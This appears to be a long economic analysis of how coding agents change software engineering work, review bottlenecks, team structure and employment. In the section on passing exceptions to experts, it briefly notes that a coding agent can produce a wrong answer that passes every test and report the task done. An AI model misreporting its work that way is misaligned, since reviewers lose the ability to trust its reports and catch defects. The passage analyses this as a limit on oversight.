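At $120 an hour, $19 pays for less than ten minutes of an engineer's time. The cost of each additional pull request is more relevant to whether the tool pays off. The researchers conservatively estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46, so about 14 of the 44 pull requests that the average developer opened in April would not have existed without it. Dividing the month's $856 among those 14 gives about $61 each before review, or half an hour of an engineer's time. The tool therefore looks worth its price if the typical extra change is worth having.

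Another twentyfold rise would bring the bill to about $17,000 per developer per month, close to the $19,200 that 160 hours of an engineer's time costs at $120 an hour. Firms would then have to ration agents' work much as they used to ration engineers' time. Because the price of a given level of ability keeps falling, as it has for machine review, the bill would get that large only if firms used agents far more or chose the most expensive models.

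The company set no spending limits, so it may have bought a lot of work of little value. Developers in the top quarter of AI use produced about three times as much after adopting AI. Average users produced 5 to 26 percent more, and light users produced no more than before. Productive developers may find more uses for AI, so giving everyone else the same budget would not necessarily triple their output.

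As with Bun, having agents rewrite GitHub's Copilot software cost less than paying a person to read all the new code would have. The AI fees came to about 15 cents per line, while a reviewer who is paid $120 an hour and reads 500 lines an hour would cost 24 cents per line.

### Development speed at an AI laboratory

The most detailed outside estimate for an AI laboratory comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put recent AI progress at about twice its earlier pace. That figure doesn't count merged code or finished products, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14 percent rise in finished tasks at the average firm. Research also has different constraints. A training experiment often produces a score that researchers can use to judge whether a change helped, without reading the code closely. But the experiment also needs scarce computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

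When Anthropic develops software for others to use, checking the code can still take much longer than writing it, as happened with the Messages API and Bun. Halving the eight weeks of checks that followed Bun's merge would have saved four weeks, while writing the code instantly would have saved only 11 days.

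## How the work of engineering teams is being reorganised

Firms that adopt coding agents shift labour from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff reports that, in the latest version of Chen and Stratton's paper, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent after adoption and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Team structures have changed less visibly. Engineering headcount has not measurably risen or fallen, and much of the evidence about smaller teams and new roles still consists of company statements.

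### From coding to review

The two percentages apply to very different amounts of time. Before agents, engineers spent about a tenth of their time on review, or four hours of a 40-hour week, so a 43 percent increase adds about an hour and three quarters. If the same engineer spent 16 hours a week coding, a 23 percent cut would free more than three and a half hours. The extra review would then take up about half of the time saved. The rest could go to planning, meetings or supervising agents, although Woodruff doesn't say whether the economists count supervision as coding.

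The number of pull requests rose by 36 percent with the same change, so an hour of coding now produces about 76 percent more of them. Reviewers clear about 5 percent fewer per hour. Each finished task takes roughly a quarter more review labour, even though four fifths of these firms have machine reviewers.

On these figures, the online shop's spending on reviewers' time would rise from $3,000 to about $4,300 a month. That is less than the $5,600 estimated from the number of review comments, because labour per pull request rises by only about 6 percent. Active reviews take 58.5 percent longer, so most of the added time is probably spent waiting, for example for the author to answer a question.

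The older tools may not have had this effect. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* answers "maybe not". Awan also found that coding effort in open-source projects hardly changed after the projects adopted agents, perhaps because nobody can reassign volunteers to review.

One executive reports a much larger shift, based on his own impression. Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev that review is now about half of a developer's job, and that a project that used to have three or four open pull requests now has more than 20. The estimates above imply that review at the average firm would rise from four hours a week to a little under six.

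### Why firms can't simply hire reviewers

People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in the Jellyfish data. Woodruff also gives a figure of 17.2 percent for reviewers "selected at random", but it is unclear what this measures. It may be the remaining reviews, since the two numbers add up to 100. If it is instead the share of reviews that would go to people who knew the code under random assignment, firms pick such reviewers almost five times as often as they would by chance.

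A newly hired reviewer knows none of the code. In the older Microsoft data, the share of reviewers' comments that colleagues found useful doubled by their third review in the same code, which suggests that people learn fairly fast. But they have to learn each part separately. If the shop's codebase has 40 parts and a new reviewer needs two practice reviews in each, she needs 80 reviews before she is fully useful everywhere, and someone who knows the code should check those changes too. Hiring therefore adds review capacity slowly, and at first it takes up some of the existing capacity.

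Woodruff goes further and argues that firms can't remove the bottleneck by hiring. The 82.8 percent figure doesn't establish this, because many firms automatically send a change to the team that owns the code. Reviewers who know the code would therefore be common even if an outsider could review it nearly as well.

Relying on the people who know the code best for reviews overloads them. DX's *What are code reviews even for* summarizes research that favours knowledgeable reviewers but warns against giving most reviews to the same few experts. Chen and Stratton's August version found that the share of workers who review rose by 14 percent. Because review labour rose by 43 percent, the average reviewer does about a quarter more reviewing than before.

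Agents could leave teams with fewer reviewers who know the code, because engineers learn less about code they neither write nor read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Few people ever understood all of a large program, so this is less alarming than it sounds, but a team gets into trouble when its code has parts that nobody understands.

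Machine reviewers can partly make up for this by rereading the surrounding code for each review. One pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a machine reviewer there spent most of its effort on existing code. But the agents tested on CRBugBench caught far fewer bugs in private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find.

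### Gains at each job level

At the company that set out to double its output, He and colleagues matched pull requests to developers' job titles. Staff and principal engineers rank above senior engineers.

| Job level | Developers | Rise in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below senior | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

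The differences between the four engineering levels are not statistically significant. The percentages are probably too high, because the estimate for all developers falls from 42 to 22 percent when the researchers compare people only within the same month. They are more useful for comparing job levels than for judging the size of the gain.

Managers' pull request output grew the most in percentage terms, probably because many had been shipping very little code. A manager who goes from two pull requests a month to 3.7 gains 86 percent, but a senior engineer who goes from 20 to 28 adds far more work for reviewers. Microsoft's 2026 data show a similar pattern for senior managers, so managers are probably returning to coding at more than one company. Neither result shows whether these managers now spend less time managing.

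Junior engineers did not gain more than their senior colleagues here, unlike at Microsoft, so the effect of experience remains unclear.

### Passing exceptions to an expert

One influential theory treats expert work as a hierarchy. In a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a later version of this model. One solver can support

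n = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers, where *z* is the share of problems that workers solve alone and *h* is the time the solver spends on each request, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem.

In code review, the solver is the experienced engineer who approves changes. At the company studied by He et al., monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21 to 44. If each review takes 15 minutes, a solver who does nothing else in a 160-hour month can review 640 pull requests, enough to cover about 30 developers at the old rate and about 15 at the new one.

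| Pull requests per engineer | Share that needs the expert | Engineers one expert can support |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | All | 30 |
| 44 | All | 15 |
| 44 | Half | 29 |
| 44 | One in five | 73 |

Faster writing halves the number of engineers an expert can support, because each review now takes a larger fraction of the time needed to produce a change. An expert can support more engineers if machines settle routine cases, which raises *z*, or shorten the expert's work on each case, which lowers *h*. The firm can then give each expert a larger team or manage with fewer experts.

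Ide and Talamàs predict different outcomes depending on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as a typical worker, people move from routine production to solving exceptions, firms become smaller and workers pass more problems upward. The recent shift from coding to review looks like this case. If the AI knows as much as the people who solve exceptions, people move back towards routine work, and firms become larger and settle more problems at the lower level. Some firms in which a single human solver supervises AI workers could produce more than any earlier firm.

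The model doesn't fully fit software development because it assumes that workers know when they have failed to solve a problem and so ask for help. A coding agent can produce a wrong answer that passes every test and report that the task is done. A firm that wants its experts to see only the problems its agents fail to solve needs a reliable way to identify them, and a machine reviewer that shares the agent's misunderstanding won't provide one.

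### Checking only the end of a chain

Work also passes sideways between specialists. The shop's subscription feature might go from a product manager to an engineer and then to a tester, and each has to explain it to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps with a cost for every hand-off. In this model, a firm can let AI complete several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the last one. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking but makes an error in the final result more likely.

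Suppose a coding agent makes a change in four steps: finding the fault, editing the code, writing tests and preparing the description. A person takes ten minutes for each check and catches any failure. The agent then redoes the steps since the last successful check, and the person checks again. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, checking after every step takes 40/*q* minutes in total on average, checking after every second step takes 20/*q*², and checking only at the end takes 10/*q*⁴.

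| Success rate per step | Check after every step | Check after every second step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 minutes | 125 minutes | 391 minutes |
| 60% | 67 minutes | 56 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 31 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 95% | 42 minutes | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |

A firm that gives an agent a four-step task does best to check every step if the agent's success rate is below 50 percent. It should check after every second step if the rate is between 50 and about 71 percent, and only at the end if the rate is higher. The number of checks therefore drops from four to two and then to one as agents improve. Because of these jumps, Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect firms to reorganize abruptly when models cross a threshold, after a period in which better models change little.

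If every check takes half as long, both thresholds stay the same, so faster review doesn't necessarily lead to longer chains. But if only the final check takes half as long, perhaps because the team has good tests for the finished feature, a single check becomes the best choice above about 59 percent.

The model assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no more effort than checking the end of a short one, which is doubtful for code. If each extra step adds five minutes to the check, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did, a single check at the end is best only above about 91 percent.

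Once firms can redraw job boundaries, the theory predicts fewer hand-offs. One person, possibly with less specialized skills, could oversee steps that used to be split across several jobs. A product manager might describe the subscription feature, have agents build and test it, and judge the result. In a knowledge hierarchy, by contrast, experts specialize further in the hard cases. Both arrangements can coexist if the product manager's change still goes to an expert whenever it affects payments.

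To test the theory, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined descriptions of the tasks in many occupations with data on how people use AI, and had a GPT model put the tasks in order. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other. In occupations where the AI-suitable steps are scattered, AI performs fewer of them. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to perform them where it also performs the neighbouring steps. These findings support the idea of chaining, though neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the data don't capture. The findings also don't show that firms have begun to redesign jobs.

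### Team size and roles

The best data on the number of engineers come from the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper. Engineering employment didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimate rules out a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so a sizeable cut is still possible. A firm could also divide the same engineers into smaller teams without changing the total. The data end in March 2026, so many firms had had little time to reorganise.

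This method compares firms before and after adoption, so it can't show whether startups need fewer people. A company that starts with three engineers and agents, and never hires the ten it would once have needed, has no pre-adoption period to compare against, and its small payroll would look normal in the data.

The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot software are the most striking examples of small teams, but in both cases an existing program defined the correct behaviour. The members of a team building a new product have to settle many more questions with each other.

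The rise in managers' coding is at most weak evidence of a change in the number of management layers. Managers who ship code might each have fewer people to manage, or the company might have removed a layer and expected the remaining managers to do more hands-on work. He et al. measured what managers produced, but not how many people reported to them. Ide and Talamàs's model doesn't help much either, because it allows firms only two layers.

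The ratio of product managers to engineers could rise or fall. If writing code takes little work but deciding what to build still takes a lot, firms need more product managers for each engineer. The complaints about unclear requirements in Madrona's survey are consistent with this. But agents can also take over some product work. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a setup in which agents produce about 50 pull requests a day and a long-running Claude chat acts as product owner for each large feature. People review a written specification before the agents divide up the work and build it. Cate expected output in November to be roughly double that of September and October. This is one engineer's account, so it can't show how common such setups are.

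Most of the evidence on code written by people outside engineering also comes from company statements. For example, Kerner reports a claim by CodeRabbit's chief executive that anyone can now write code. The closest measurement is the 86 percent gain among managers, but many of them presumably used to be engineers. Firms could count contributions from outside engineering by matching pull requests to job titles, as He and colleagues did for engineers and managers.

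### Deciding who must approve a change

Many firms are changing who has to approve code changes. The simplest approach is to base approval on risk. An online shop, for example, could let a machine approve a new button colour, require a colleague to approve a change to the search page, and require a payments expert to approve anything that charges a customer. He et al. advise firms to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more.

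Agents can help sort pull requests for review. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex triage batches of incoming pull requests to popular open-source projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time. The risk is that the agent classes a dangerous change as routine and no person looks at it.

Named code owners make it clear who should review a change and who answers for it. Google required an owner's approval long before coding agents existed. As agents produce more changes, a single owner can become the bottleneck for a whole part of the product. A shop, for example, would be wise to name at least two owners for its payment code and have both review it regularly.

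Some firms require a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. A company in one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews introduced this rule after outages. The rule takes up a lot of senior engineers' time when agents write most of the code. By the end of He and colleagues' study, the company they studied labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored, so the rule would have covered nearly all of them. A senior engineer with four junior colleagues who each open 44 pull requests a month would spend 44 hours a month approving them at 15 minutes each, over a quarter of her working time. A rule based on what a change could break will stay useful for longer than one based on who wrote it.

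The business software company Salesforce has kept its human reviewers but changed what they see. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the company's code volume rose by about 30 percent and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer each quarter, but the time people spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell. The company concluded that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with these changes.

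A system called Prizm groups related edits by purpose instead of listing them file by file. If a developer changes the delivery fee in the payment code, the settings and the checkout page, the reviewer sees those edits together. Prizm also brings in the original task and past defects, and flags security problems and risky design choices. Analysing a large change can take five minutes, so Prizm does it in the background before the reviewer arrives.

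Prizm addresses a problem older than coding agents. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, cited by DX, understanding the reason for a change was among the top three difficulties in review, and only 26 percent of developers said they always wrote a detailed description. Prizm could also make it easier for people to review code they don't know well, so more people could review usefully. Appajodu and Boyapati say early use went well, but they give no figures for review time or escaped defects afterwards, so it is unclear whether reviewers now read large changes more carefully or just find them easier to approve.

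## Whether cheaper software means fewer or more engineers

When each engineer produces more software, the same amount of software takes fewer engineers, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers may order more. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which nobody has measured well. The number of software developers in the United States was still growing in early 2026, but companies there hired less than half as many engineers in the year to April 2026 as at the 2022 peak. AI probably explains only part of that fall.

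### The basic formula

Suppose an agency with 100 engineers builds online shops for other companies, and agents raise its finished software per engineer to *A* times the old level. If its price follows its labour cost, the price falls to 1/*A* of what it was. How much more customers then order depends on *ε* (epsilon), the elasticity of demand for software, which is the percentage rise in software bought when its price falls by one percent. Orders grow to *A*^*ε* times their old level. The number of engineers the agency needs, as a multiple of the old number, is

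employment = A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

If productivity rises by 14 percent, the agency's price falls by 12 percent. The 14 percent is Chen and Stratton's November estimate of the rise in finished tasks at firms that adopt agents. If the elasticity is 0.5, orders rise by 7 percent and the agency needs 94 engineers. If it is 1.5, orders rise by 22 percent and the agency needs 107.

| Productivity gain | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
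|---|---|---|---|
| 14 percent | 6% fewer jobs | No change | 7% more jobs |
| Fourfold | Half as many jobs | No change | Twice as many jobs |

The fourfold case is close to the simulation for 2031 in which review speeds up as fast as coding. If review stays slow, productivity rises little and employment can't change much in either direction. Slow review therefore limits job losses when demand for software is inelastic and limits job growth when it is elastic.

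### What the formula leaves out

Prices may not fall as much as labour costs. The largest group of American coders works at firms that develop software under contract, according to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists. Competition for contracts should push those firms' prices down. But a company that sells one program to thousands of customers can keep its price and take the savings as profit. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a fourfold productivity gain would double employment if prices fell by the same factor. If prices only halve, sales rise to 2.8 times their old level and employment falls by 29 percent.

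Agents also cost money. At the company that set out to double its output, Claude Code fees reached about 4.5 percent of the cost of an engineer at $120 an hour. If the agency paid that much for a 14 percent gain, its price would fall by 8 percent instead of 12. At an elasticity of 1.5, that smaller price cut would leave the number of jobs roughly unchanged instead of raising it by 7 percent.

Productivity can also rise faster than customers find uses for more software. Crane and Soto think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. If productivity rose fourfold and the elasticity of demand were 0.5 at first and 1.5 eventually, employment would fall to half its original level, then rise to twice its original level. Buyers who expect software to be much cheaper next year may also postpone their orders.

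Some of the omitted factors could help engineers. Agents may make entirely new products possible, which would raise demand for software at every price. If firms then want more engineers than they can find, some of the benefit goes into higher pay instead of more jobs. The extra work could also go to people with other job titles, such as the managers who have returned to coding.

The formula assumes that every piece of software still needs some engineering work. If agents could do every step, the price of software would depend on the cost of computing, and extra demand would create no engineering jobs.

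### How strongly demand responds to price

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) comes closest to an estimate. It divides US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer rose by 150 percent from 2003 to 2025, thanks to tools such as automated testing and cloud computing. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3 percent a year, so the number of developers also rose.

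These figures would imply an elasticity of about 2 if falling prices had caused all the growth in output, but over the same period people also bought smartphones and businesses moved online, and both would have increased demand for software at any price. If such changes alone would have raised demand by 4.8 percent a year, nearly tripling it over the period, the elasticity is only 1, and if they would have raised it by 7 percent a year, it is 0.5. The data are consistent with all of these cases, so they show that employment can grow alongside productivity, but not that productivity caused the growth.

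Even a good estimate of how demand for software responded to lower prices in the past might not hold in the future. Bessen gives the example of cloth, which machines made much cheaper during the 19th century. Demand grew so fast that employment in textiles rose for decades, until people had most of the cloth they wanted and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Consumer apps show early signs of such a limit, as the number of new products has risen but total use has not. Companies' internal software may be much further from that limit.

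Bessen asks why a 50 percent productivity gain from AI should reduce employment when an earlier 150 percent gain did not. One possible answer is that AI could raise productivity faster than customers can change their businesses. The earlier gain took 22 years, whereas in the optimistic simulation productivity more than quadruples in five.

### Why value may move to people who can check

The elasticity affects how many engineers firms need, but pay also depends on which skills remain scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work.) Computing power and accumulated data make automation cheaper very quickly, but verification gets cheaper more slowly because it depends on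 people's time and experience.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples from the online shop are illustrations.

| | People can afford to verify it | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": deleting a setting nobody uses, with good tests | "Runaway risk": rewriting the payment system without good tests |
| Hard to automate | "Human artisan": getting a supplier to repair its stock list | "Pure tacit": sensing that a new service will annoy loyal customers |

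In the model, work that is easy to measure eventually pays little more than the cost of the computing that could replace it, even if it takes years of training. Money goes instead to people who can verify a result or who will pay if it is wrong. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarizes the advice to companies as treating verification as a product.

Suppose two agencies use the same coding agents and offer to cover any losses from defects in a gift-card system. Each change has a 20 percent chance of containing a defect that would cost $5,000. If the first agency's reviews catch 82 percent of defects, it can expect to pay out about $180 per change, while the second, whose reviews catch half, can expect to pay $500. The first can undercut the second by more than $300 a change, and some of that advantage should go to its reviewers as higher pay.

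The most worrying work is cheap to automate but expensive to verify. Firms have a reason to release it unchecked, because they keep the savings while customers and others bear some of the losses. Catalini and colleagues warn that measured output could then be high but worth much less than it seems. The number of bug reports stayed flat in Chen and Stratton's data, which is some evidence that this isn't happening in software so far.

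### What happens if checking also becomes cheap

People who can check agents' work keep their advantage only while checking is scarce. Catalini and colleagues expect it to stay scarce, partly because an AI reviewer may share the coding agent's blind spots. That is a real weakness, but machine review has still improved quickly, as the CRBugBench results show. Their model's assumption that verification costs depend mainly on human time therefore already looks too strong for finding bugs in code.

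Faster review would make an extra hour of a reviewer's time more valuable at first, then suddenly less valuable once she can keep up with the agents. Suppose the shop's agents open 40 useful pull requests a week, each worth $100 once approved, and an engineer spends five hours reviewing them. If she approves four an hour, she gets through 20, and a sixth hour would be worth $400. If better tools let her approve six an hour, the sixth hour would be worth $600. At eight an hour, she finishes all 40 in five hours, and a sixth hour would be worth nothing.

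Agents can always open more pull requests, but that helps an engineer only if her company has more changes worth making. Once writing code costs almost nothing, review is most of the remaining labour, and the employment formula applies to reviewers. If reviewers become twice as productive, the number of reviewing jobs rises by 41 percent when demand elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when it is 0.5.

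Experts may speed this up themselves by writing down what they know, which creates the material that trains their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". A payments engineer who writes a test for every past billing error makes the shop safer, but she also makes her own next review less necessary. The agency with better reviewers could lose its advantage in the same way if rivals can buy equally good checks.

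Some work would remain scarce for longer. Willison (2026) quotes an essay that lists three things that are hard to automate: deciding what to build, verifying it and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding that both require. Willison, a programmer, finds that AI already helps with deciding and verifying, and thinks deep understanding is the key to the value a person adds. This is one experienced engineer's judgement, but it suggests that knowledge of the business may hold its value better than skill at spotting errors in code. Accountability is less certain to benefit engineers, because an insurer could cover the loss from a failed change if machines can reliably estimate how often changes will fail.

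Job advertisements show some sign of this shift. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings for product managers, who decide what to build, have grown by 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring for five core product roles rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. The rise began before coding agents, so agents can't fully explain it.

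### Employment at firms that adopt AI

In Chen and Stratton's August estimates, neither engineering jobs nor total employment, measured from LinkedIn profiles, changed significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates don't rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent in engineering jobs, but they do rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment.

The narrower limit, on total employment, does not rule out large cuts among engineers. If engineers are an eighth of a firm's staff, dismissing a fifth of them lowers total employment by only 2.5 percent, which is within that limit. The limit for engineers is also too wide to settle much. If productivity rises by 14 percent and lower prices attract no new orders, the formula predicts a 12 percent fall in jobs. That fall is within the limit for engineers, so the data are compatible with any elasticity from zero upwards.

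Firm-level results have another weakness as a guide to the whole industry. A firm that adopts agents early may win customers from slower rivals and keep all its engineers, while the rivals hire fewer. The firm's demand would then look more elastic than the market's.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides clearer evidence of an effect, from 5,425 large firms that used GitHub's service for businesses. Firms that bought Copilot went on to employ 1.8 percent more software engineers, but they had already been growing. To separate Copilot's effect from that earlier growth, the economists used the dates when each firm's existing GitHub contract came up for review. GitHub and its customers had set these dates before Copilot for businesses launched in January 2023, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. An early review date therefore made a firm more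 likely to adopt Copilot early, whether or not the firm was growing.

A year after the review, Copilot adoption was 19 percentage points higher and hiring of technical workers was about 8 percent lower. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review cut their technical hiring by about 36 percent. The interval runs from 3 to 65 percent, so the size is very uncertain. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts didn't change, which supports the view that Copilot caused the fall in technical hiring. Departures didn't rise, and the number of technical staff didn't detectably change.

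A large cut in hiring can be hard to detect in headcount. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers and would normally hire 30 and lose 22 in a year, close to the average rates for all staff in the sample. If it hires 36 percent fewer, it ends the year with about 97 engineers instead of 108, or 10 percent fewer. But the reviews changed adoption at only about one firm in five, so the average difference across firms would be about 2 percent. Chen and Stratton's estimate also doesn't rule out a 10 percent fall, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

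The size of the hiring cut is still puzzling, because Copilot was mainly autocomplete and chat in 2023 and 2024, and Chen and Stratton found that such tools had almost no effect on finished tasks. Firms may have hired less because they expected AI to reduce their need for engineers later. If so, hiring could recover at firms where the gains are smaller than expected.

### Jobs, vacancies and pay in 2026

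Bessen counted 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Official employer surveys, which classify jobs differently, counted 1.69 million in 2025. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021.

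Employment growth has slowed in the broader group of occupations in which programming matters most, which Crane and Soto identified using a government database of job skills. The group includes web developers, database administrators and statisticians as well as software developers, and covers about 5.7 million jobs. Employment in it grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. If the number of software developers rose as fast as Bessen reports, employment in the rest of the group must have fallen, so some of the growth in developers may reflect changes in job titles.

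More recent data on vacancies and hiring are mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reported in July 2026 that US software vacancies had risen by almost 15 percent since February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, while overall vacancies fell by 7 percent. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May. Rachitsky's data on technology companies worldwide, which run to the autumn, show a much weaker market.

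| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| US software vacancies on Indeed, June 2026 | 27.5% below February 2020 | About 37% below in February 2025 |
| Open engineering roles at technology companies, November 2026 | Up 2.5% in a year | Up 29% in 2024 |
| US software engineers hired, year to April 2026 | About 113,000 | 239,000 at the 2022 peak |

Employment can rise while hiring is low because most hires replace people who leave. When fewer engineers change jobs, companies have fewer positions to refill. It is odder that openings for engineers have risen by 44 percent since January 2024 while hiring has fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky thinks this means good engineers are getting harder to find. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and the two figures come from different datasets, one global and one American.

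Pay has been steadier than hiring. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, although hiring fewer low-paid beginners raises the average and can hide a fall in wages. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment of young developers has dropped by about 20 percent. Lemire puts developers' average pay at $148,000, slightly more than in 2021, but unless that comparison adjusts for inflation, their purchasing power has fallen. Pay in software job advertisements grew by 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, and its trend is volatile but upward, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

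Layoffs are an unreliable sign of AI's effect because companies choose which reason to announce. According to headlines collected in DeFoor Report's *AI and Jobs* (2026), the software company SUSE blamed AI and automation when it cut one in ten workers in November, while the design company Canva cut jobs amid a slowdown in its business. AI can also eliminate engineers' jobs by replacing a company's product, even if coding agents write none of the company's code. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* gives the examples of Chegg, which offers homework help, and Stack Overflow.

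*AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 14 percent of respondents said AI had reduced their company's workforce and two thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32 percent had expected a reduction. These answers cover all jobs, not only engineering.

### Other causes of the slowdown

Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that vacancies rose and fell more sharply in software than in any other field it compared. They more than doubled by 2022, then fell to about a third below their 2020 level. The decline began before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started it. Late in 2025, an Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive still attributed weak technology hiring partly to overstaffing after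 the pandemic and partly to AI.

Interest rates rose from March 2022, which made it more expensive to finance projects that pay off years later. That year, American companies also had to start spreading the tax deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in mid-2025. The two tax changes may therefore have contributed to the earlier fall in vacancies and the recent recovery.

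Crane and Soto tried to remove such causes by estimating how many coders there would be if they had remained a constant share of each industry's staff. If higher interest rates make a software company cut all kinds of jobs equally, this method doesn't count the cut. With this adjustment, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before, which adds up to roughly 500,000 missing jobs in three years. Occupations with little exposure to AI showed no consistent slowdown. The slowdown also appeared in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

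Their method can't control for a cause that affects coders more than their colleagues. For example, higher interest rates may lead a bank to postpone a new app but keep all its branches open. The result is also somewhat fragile. When the economists made their group of coding occupations a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance. A formal test also placed the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, although the gap widened mainly from mid-2024.

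The formula gives another reason to doubt that AI's productivity gains explain the whole shortfall of 500,000 jobs, which is about 9 percent of coder employment. In Bessen's data, output per developer grew by 6.0 percent a year after 2022, compared with 3.9 percent before, so by 2025 it was about 6 percent higher than on the old trend. Even if AI caused all of that extra growth and demand did not respond to lower prices, it would explain only two thirds of the shortfall. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would explain one third. The rest would have to come from other causes or from firms that stopped hiring in anticipation, which Crane and Soto also consider possible.

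Offshoring has less support as an explanation, at least for 2026. If American companies were moving engineering work to India on a large scale, technology vacancies there should be rising, but IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports that technology hiring had weakened, with vacancies in IT infrastructure and support down 24 percent. However, this covers only a short period, and total Indian vacancies were 84 percent above their pre-pandemic level, so jobs may have moved earlier.

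### The strongest case for fewer engineers

Firms seem to have cut hiring in response to Copilot when it could do little more than suggest lines of code. Agents can now complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The need to review their code has limited their effect, but machine reviewers are improving. Productivity could therefore rise much faster than ever before, while customers still need years to find new uses for software and reorganize around them.

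Elastic demand also protects engineers' jobs only while producing software requires their work. Bessen expects more jobs in the near future but accepts that employment could fall if companies could produce software without human labour. Every improvement in machine review brings routine changes closer to needing no human labour. A company might then order ten times as much software and still employ fewer engineers.

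### The strongest case for more engineers

People have predicted fewer engineers before, but the number of developers has grown through two decades of better tools. Beck's *programming deflation* invokes Jevons' paradox, the idea that people use more of something when it becomes cheaper because it is worth using for more purposes. Employment rises only if use grows more than productivity. That is plausible for software, because companies have long lists of projects, like the Bun rewrite, that were never worth an engineer's time.

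An occupation can also lose tasks to machines without losing jobs. Crane and Soto give the example of American bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their work, and tellers became a smaller share of bank staff, but their number stayed about the same after 1980. Lower branch costs and changes in regulation encouraged banks to open more branches.

Looking across many occupations, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues likewise find that AI reduces demand for the occupations most exposed to it, but that firms which adopt it grow and hire more, so the overall effect on employment is modest. The new jobs may not be for engineers, though. Software vacancies have recovered since agents appeared, which is more direct evidence about engineers, but the recovery is recent and may already have stalled.

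For the next year or two, slow hiring looks more likely than mass dismissals, because firms have so far adjusted mainly by not replacing people who leave. The official US projection also shows modest change. *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), an AI-written news summary from DoNews, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, or about 175,000 jobs. This is about 1 percent a year, roughly the rate at which coding jobs have grown since 2022. If productivity quadruples over the decade, the formula gives 10 percent growth only at an elasticity of about 1.07. A slightly different value would make the projection badly wrong, and at 0.8 the number of developers would fall by a quarter.

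## Entry-level engineers and the supply of future reviewers

In a large sample of American firms, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of mid-career and senior developers grew. AI probably explains part of the fall, but much of it happened before coding agents came into wide use. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they could run short of experienced reviewers. That shortage would take years to appear, and machine review may have reduced the need for reviewers by then.

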